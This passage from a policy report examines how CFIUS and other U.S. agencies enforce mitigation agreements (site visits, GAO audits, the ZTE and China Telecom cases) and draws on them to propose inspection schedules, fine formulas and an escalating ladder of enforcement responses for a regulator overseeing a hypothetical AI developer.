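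The U.S. Treasury's *CFIUS Enforcement* lists remedies including court injunctions and orders requiring a company to file its future covered transactions with CFIUS for up to five years. An AI agency could similarly require a developer that conceals a breach to submit all its new models for testing, including those below the usual capability threshold.

### Site visits

During a visit, officials interview executives and ordinary employees, inspect records and systems, and check who can enter buildings or log in to networks. They often bring specialists, such as Navy engineers or Army chemists. Afterward they may order changes. In one case they told a company to update a policy and its training.

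| Year | Agreements at year's end | Site visits | Largest share of agreements that officials could have visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 | 43 | 17% |
| 2024 | 242 | 79 | 33% |
| 2025 | 234 | 40 | 17% |

The 2023 figures come from Thompson Hine (2024), a law firm, and the others from CFIUS. The last column assumes that officials never visited the same company twice. The true share is probably lower, because some complex agreements need several visits a year.

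MLex (2026) attributes the 2024 peak in visits to the Biden administration's emphasis on compliance and finds an average of 39 visits a year for the other four years it examined. On that view, visits returned to normal in 2025. Lapses in government funding may also have reduced that year's number, since CFIUS says its agencies faced considerable staff shortages.

Company reports, security officers and outside audits supplement the visits and help CFIUS monitor the many companies it doesn't visit. Officials choose where to go based on the type of risk, the complexity of the agreement and the company's record. An agreement that only requires a company to keep making a product may need no visit. According to Colin Costello, a Freshfields lawyer who used to represent the intelligence agencies on CFIUS, companies report most violations themselves.

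Treasury officials told GAO that visits should generally take place at least once a year, but that they made only about one every three years for many agreements. At the 2025 rate, visiting every company once would take almost six years.

CFIUS officials agree on an agenda with the company before a visit, which creates the same problem as a monitor's announced reviews. Inspectors should be able to enter Alder's offices and data centers without notice, at least to copy logs and check the inventory of weights. They can schedule interviews later.

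AI inspections would also have to be more frequent than CFIUS's. If six developers each had two models under agreement and inspectors visited each model's operations once a quarter, they would make 48 visits a year for 12 agreements, more than CFIUS made for 234 agreements in 2025. The first visit to each model's operations should take place within 30 days of release. Remote tests can cover the weeks between visits.

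### What GAO found in 2024

GAO examined enforcement at five CFIUS member agencies. A monitoring agency could agree on a repair plan by itself, but a fine needed the consent of every CFIUS member, and the committee had no written procedure for reaching it. The public guidelines didn't set a time limit for each step, identify the officials who had to agree, or explain how to settle a disagreement. Officials said this delayed action against violations and used up staff time.

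The agencies were also short of staff. The Defense Department wanted each case officer to handle no more than 15 agreements, but each had about 27. The Energy Department sometimes declined to lead the monitoring of agreements in its own field because it lacked the resources. The Treasury planned to roughly double its monitoring staff, but it had estimated how many people it needed without a proper assessment.

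New agreements take the most work because officials have to approve people, policies and outside firms. Defense Department officials said that agreements often give them a fixed period for this, and that they may lose the chance to object if they miss the deadline. Alder's agreement gives the agency five business days to object to a new partner or a change to the model. An overworked agency could therefore approve a dangerous change by not responding in time. For serious changes, such as weakening a safeguard, Alder should have to wait until the agency answers, and a senior official should take over if the deadline passes.

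The Treasury accepted all five of GAO's recommendations. By January 2026, GAO considered three of them complete.

| Recommendation | Treasury's response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Write down how the committee decides on enforcement | It drafted procedures and asked other members for comments. | Open |
| Write down how the committee reviews old agreements | Members agreed on procedures and a review every two years. | Implemented |
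| State the purpose of the larger monitoring staff | It set out four objectives and a target caseload for each employee. | Implemented |
| Analyze whether the staff is large enough | It began to reassess staffing. | Open |
| Coordinate staffing with the other agencies | It arranged meetings twice a year. | Implemented |

MLex reports that the Treasury's CFIUS program grew from 88 full-time positions in fiscal 2023 to 122 a year later, although many of these employees review new deals rather than monitor old ones.

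The missing enforcement procedure is the more serious of the two open items, because the committee cannot impose a fine unless its members agree on one. In August 2025, GAO's *Treasury Priority Recommendations* named CFIUS mitigation as an area needing attention. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter sent the following June, highlighted three other areas. The letter does not give the status of individual recommendations, so the Treasury may have finished the work by then, or GAO may have found other problems more urgent.

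### What outsiders can't know

Nobody outside the government can calculate how often companies comply with CFIUS agreements, because CFIUS doesn't publish how many violations it finds. The four breach penalties of 2024 amount to fewer than two for every 100 active agreements, but CFIUS says that many violations don't lead to a penalty.

GAO's auditors saw some of the missing figures but could not publish them because the Treasury classed them as sensitive. These were the number of letters about potential violations, the number of agreements each agency manages and the number of staff who monitor the agreements. The public also usually doesn't learn which companies CFIUS has fined.

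Even the officials had trouble counting violations. Agencies kept different kinds of records, and one incident that a company reported might turn out to be several violations or none. Treasury officials told GAO that most violations had been minor or technical, such as a missed deadline. That may be accurate, but it covers only the violations somebody noticed, and outsiders cannot check it.

CFIUS's record shows that companies sometimes break mitigation agreements in ways that matter and that officials sometimes find out, but it can't establish that the agreements work.

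An AI agency could publish better figures while still protecting trade secrets. Each year it could report how many terms it checked, how many violations it found at each level of severity, who discovered them, and how long the repairs took. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers might guess which company a figure refers to. That seems acceptable for most violations, but the agency should withhold details of a weakness until the developer has fixed it.

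### Two harsher precedents

#### ZTE

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, depended on American chips and software. In March 2017 it agreed to pay about $1.2 billion, $300 million of it suspended, for illegally shipping American technology to Iran and North Korea. The Commerce Department also banned ZTE from buying American goods for seven years, but suspended the ban as long as ZTE complied with the settlement.

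In April 2018, Commerce activated the ban. ZTE had told officials that it had disciplined the employees involved, but it had paid nearly all of them their full bonuses. Within a month the company announced that it had stopped its main operations.

President Trump then intervened on ZTE's behalf, and in June Commerce agreed to a new settlement. ZTE had to:

- pay another $1 billion;
- place $400 million in escrow, which it would lose if it broke the settlement;
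- replace its board and senior management;
- pay for a team of compliance coordinators inside the company for ten years, chosen by Commerce and answerable to it; and
- accept a new ten-year ban, again suspended.

Commerce could act quickly because it had set the punishment in advance and only had to find a breach. It could also draw on the money in escrow. But the ban threatened the company's survival, and the government kept it in full force for only about three months. A developer might doubt that officials would ever shut down a service with millions of users. A suspended penalty is more believable if it is mild enough for the government to impose, such as a 30-day halt to one version of a model.

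#### China Telecom Americas

China Telecom Americas, the American subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company, needed authorization from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to provide telephone service between the United States and other countries. In 2007 it gave the Justice Department, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security a letter of assurances that included a promise to protect American customers' records from unauthorized access.

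Federal agencies recommended in April 2020 that the FCC revoke the authorization. The FCC did so in October 2021 and gave the company 60 days to stop the service. It found that the company had willfully violated two of the five provisions in its letter. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in December 2022.

The FCC revoked the company's permission to operate both because of the broken promises and because it concluded that the Chinese government could control the company and use its access to American networks for spying. The case is therefore weaker evidence about how an agency would treat a breach by an American AI developer. It does show that breaching a mitigation agreement can help justify ending a company's permission to operate, provided that the company needs permission. Even so, the revocation came 18 months after it was recommended.

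### When a breach pays

A simple model helps in setting a fine. Let G be what a company gains from a breach, p the chance that somebody detects it, and F the fine. The breach pays if:

G > p × F

To remove the expected profit from a breach, the fine must be larger than the company's gain divided by its chance of being caught. If a company gains $10 million and has a one in five chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $50 million.

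Suppose Alder could earn an extra $2 million a week by secretly loosening its classifier, and the public version will be on sale for 26 weeks. If the breach went undetected, Alder would earn an extra $52 million. Frequent checks lower the fine needed to deter the breach because they make the agency more likely to catch it and to stop it early, when Alder has gained less.

| Check | Chance of detection | Alder's average gain | Fine needed to remove the profit |
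|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional visit, at CFIUS's 2025 rate | 9% | $52 million | About $580 million |
| One audit at the end | 50% | $52 million | $104 million |
| Monthly tests that usually stop the breach after five weeks | 90% | $14.2 million | About $16 million |
| Weekly tests that almost always stop it after two weeks | 99% | $4.5 million | About $4.5 million |

The 9 percent is roughly the chance that a randomly timed CFIUS visit would fall within six months. The example generously assumes that any visit would reveal the breach, but only at the end. The other chances and times are illustrative. The average gain in the last two rows includes cases where nobody notices the breach and Alder keeps the full $52 million.

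Detection doesn't always lead to a fine. If the agency fines only half of the breaches it detects, every amount in the last column doubles. A delayed fine also deters less. For a company that values money a year from now at 15 percent less than money today, a $60 million fine due in three years is equivalent to a fine of about $37 million paid today.

The model assumes that someone at the company weighs the costs. But many violations are accidents, which better training may prevent more cheaply than a larger fine. Managers may also care more about this quarter's bonus than about a fine that shareholders will pay years later. Alder could hold back part of its executives' bonuses for two years and cancel them after a serious breach. ZTE's case suggests that an inspector should check that it does.

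A fine that cancels the company's gain may still be tiny compared with the harm to everyone else. If Alder saves $1 million on security and a thief takes the weights as a result, fining Alder will not recover them.

### Choosing a base for fines

Until late 2024, CFIUS could fine a company up to $250,000 per violation of a mitigation agreement or the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A November 2024 rule raised the fixed amount to $5 million. It also lets CFIUS use the value of the violator's interest in the American business, which can allow a larger fine when the original purchase price was small. The limit for each misstatement also rose from $250,000 to $5 million, so the five misstatements in the 2024 case could now bring fines of up to $25 million.

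These rules work because an investment has a price, but a developer that releases its own model isn't buying anything. The fine would then be only the fixed amount, which a company with annual revenue of $10 billion would earn in less than five hours.

Turnover is the most obvious replacement. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same company, 3 percent would be $300 million. Using only the model's own revenue would be a mistake, because a developer may give a model away to attract customers to its other products.

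Turnover works badly for a young developer that has raised billions of dollars but sold little. A company with $20 million in revenue would face a maximum of $600,000, even if it had spent $500 million on training the model. A statute could set the ceiling at the highest of three amounts:

1. 3 percent of the corporate group's worldwide turnover;
2. 10 percent of the cost of training the model; or
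3. three times the estimated gain from the breach.

This is a maximum, and most fines should be far lower. A small developer shouldn't go bankrupt over an honest mistake.

### A ladder of responses

CFIUS fined T-Mobile in 2024 for breaches that began in August 2020. By comparison, Anthropic shared its first Mythos model in April 2026 and released Mythos 5 in June. If the agency took as long as CFIUS did, it would be punishing a developer over a model that hardly anyone still used, far too late to protect the public.

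Treasury officials told GAO that when a company breaches a CFIUS agreement, they generally start with remediation, even while they consider a fine. An AI agency should likewise separate protection from punishment. It can restrict a model within hours on good but incomplete evidence, because it can lift the restriction if the evidence proves wrong. It can wait to impose a fine until both sides have argued about who was at fault.

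| Response | When it suits | Time limit for the agency | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | A minor first breach, such as a late report | Two business days | Alder fixes the problem within five business days. |
| Formal finding | A repeated minor breach, or one that could have caused harm | Ten business days | Alder completes a repair plan and an inspector checks it. |
| Restriction | A safeguard or access control that has stopped working | The same day | The affected function passes a new test. |
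| Fine | A serious, repeated or concealed breach | 90 days | Alder pays, with part suspended if it completes repairs. |
| Suspension | Likely serious harm that a restriction can't prevent | The same day | Alder repairs the fault, or 14 days pass without a judge's extension. |
| Court-appointed receiver | Refusal to obey a suspension | An application to the court within one day | The court returns control to Alder. |

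The agency should be free to start at any level of enforcement. For example, if an unvetted user gets into the partner version, the account should be closed without waiting for a formal finding. One named official should decide on fines after hearing Alder's reply, so that a disagreement among agencies can't block a case for years. Alder could appeal to a court, but an appeal shouldn't automatically lift a restriction.

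A suspension, like the stop order in Alder's agreement, should cover only the version with the problem, because officials might hesitate to use one that also cut off defenders. If the weights are already public, the agency could only fine the developer or put stricter conditions on its next model.

The last step has a recent precedent involving Suirui, the Chinese company that bought Jupiter Systems. In May 2026 a federal court put Jupiter under a receiver, who runs the business on the court's behalf while the government's lawsuit continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) explains that the judge saw no lesser remedy that would deal with the security risk in the meantime. The court let the companies argue that CFIUS had denied them a fair process, but found that they had seen the unclassified evidence and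 had a chance to answer it.

The receiver took control more than ten months after the President ordered the sale. For a model, a court would have to act within days, and the receiver would need engineers who could secure the weights and shut down the servers. The agency should keep a list of qualified people and have Alder document the shutdown procedure before the release.

Companies will report their own breaches only if they expect to pay less by reporting them than by hiding them. Suppose the full fine is $50 million and Alder thinks the agency has a 40 percent chance of discovering the breach. Hiding it has an expected cost of $20 million, so the fine for a breach that Alder reports promptly must be below $20 million, a discount of more than 60 percent. If better monitoring raises the chance of discovery to 80 percent, a discount of just over 20 percent is enough. The agreement should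 state the discount in advance and exclude any company that reports only after an inspector has started asking questions.
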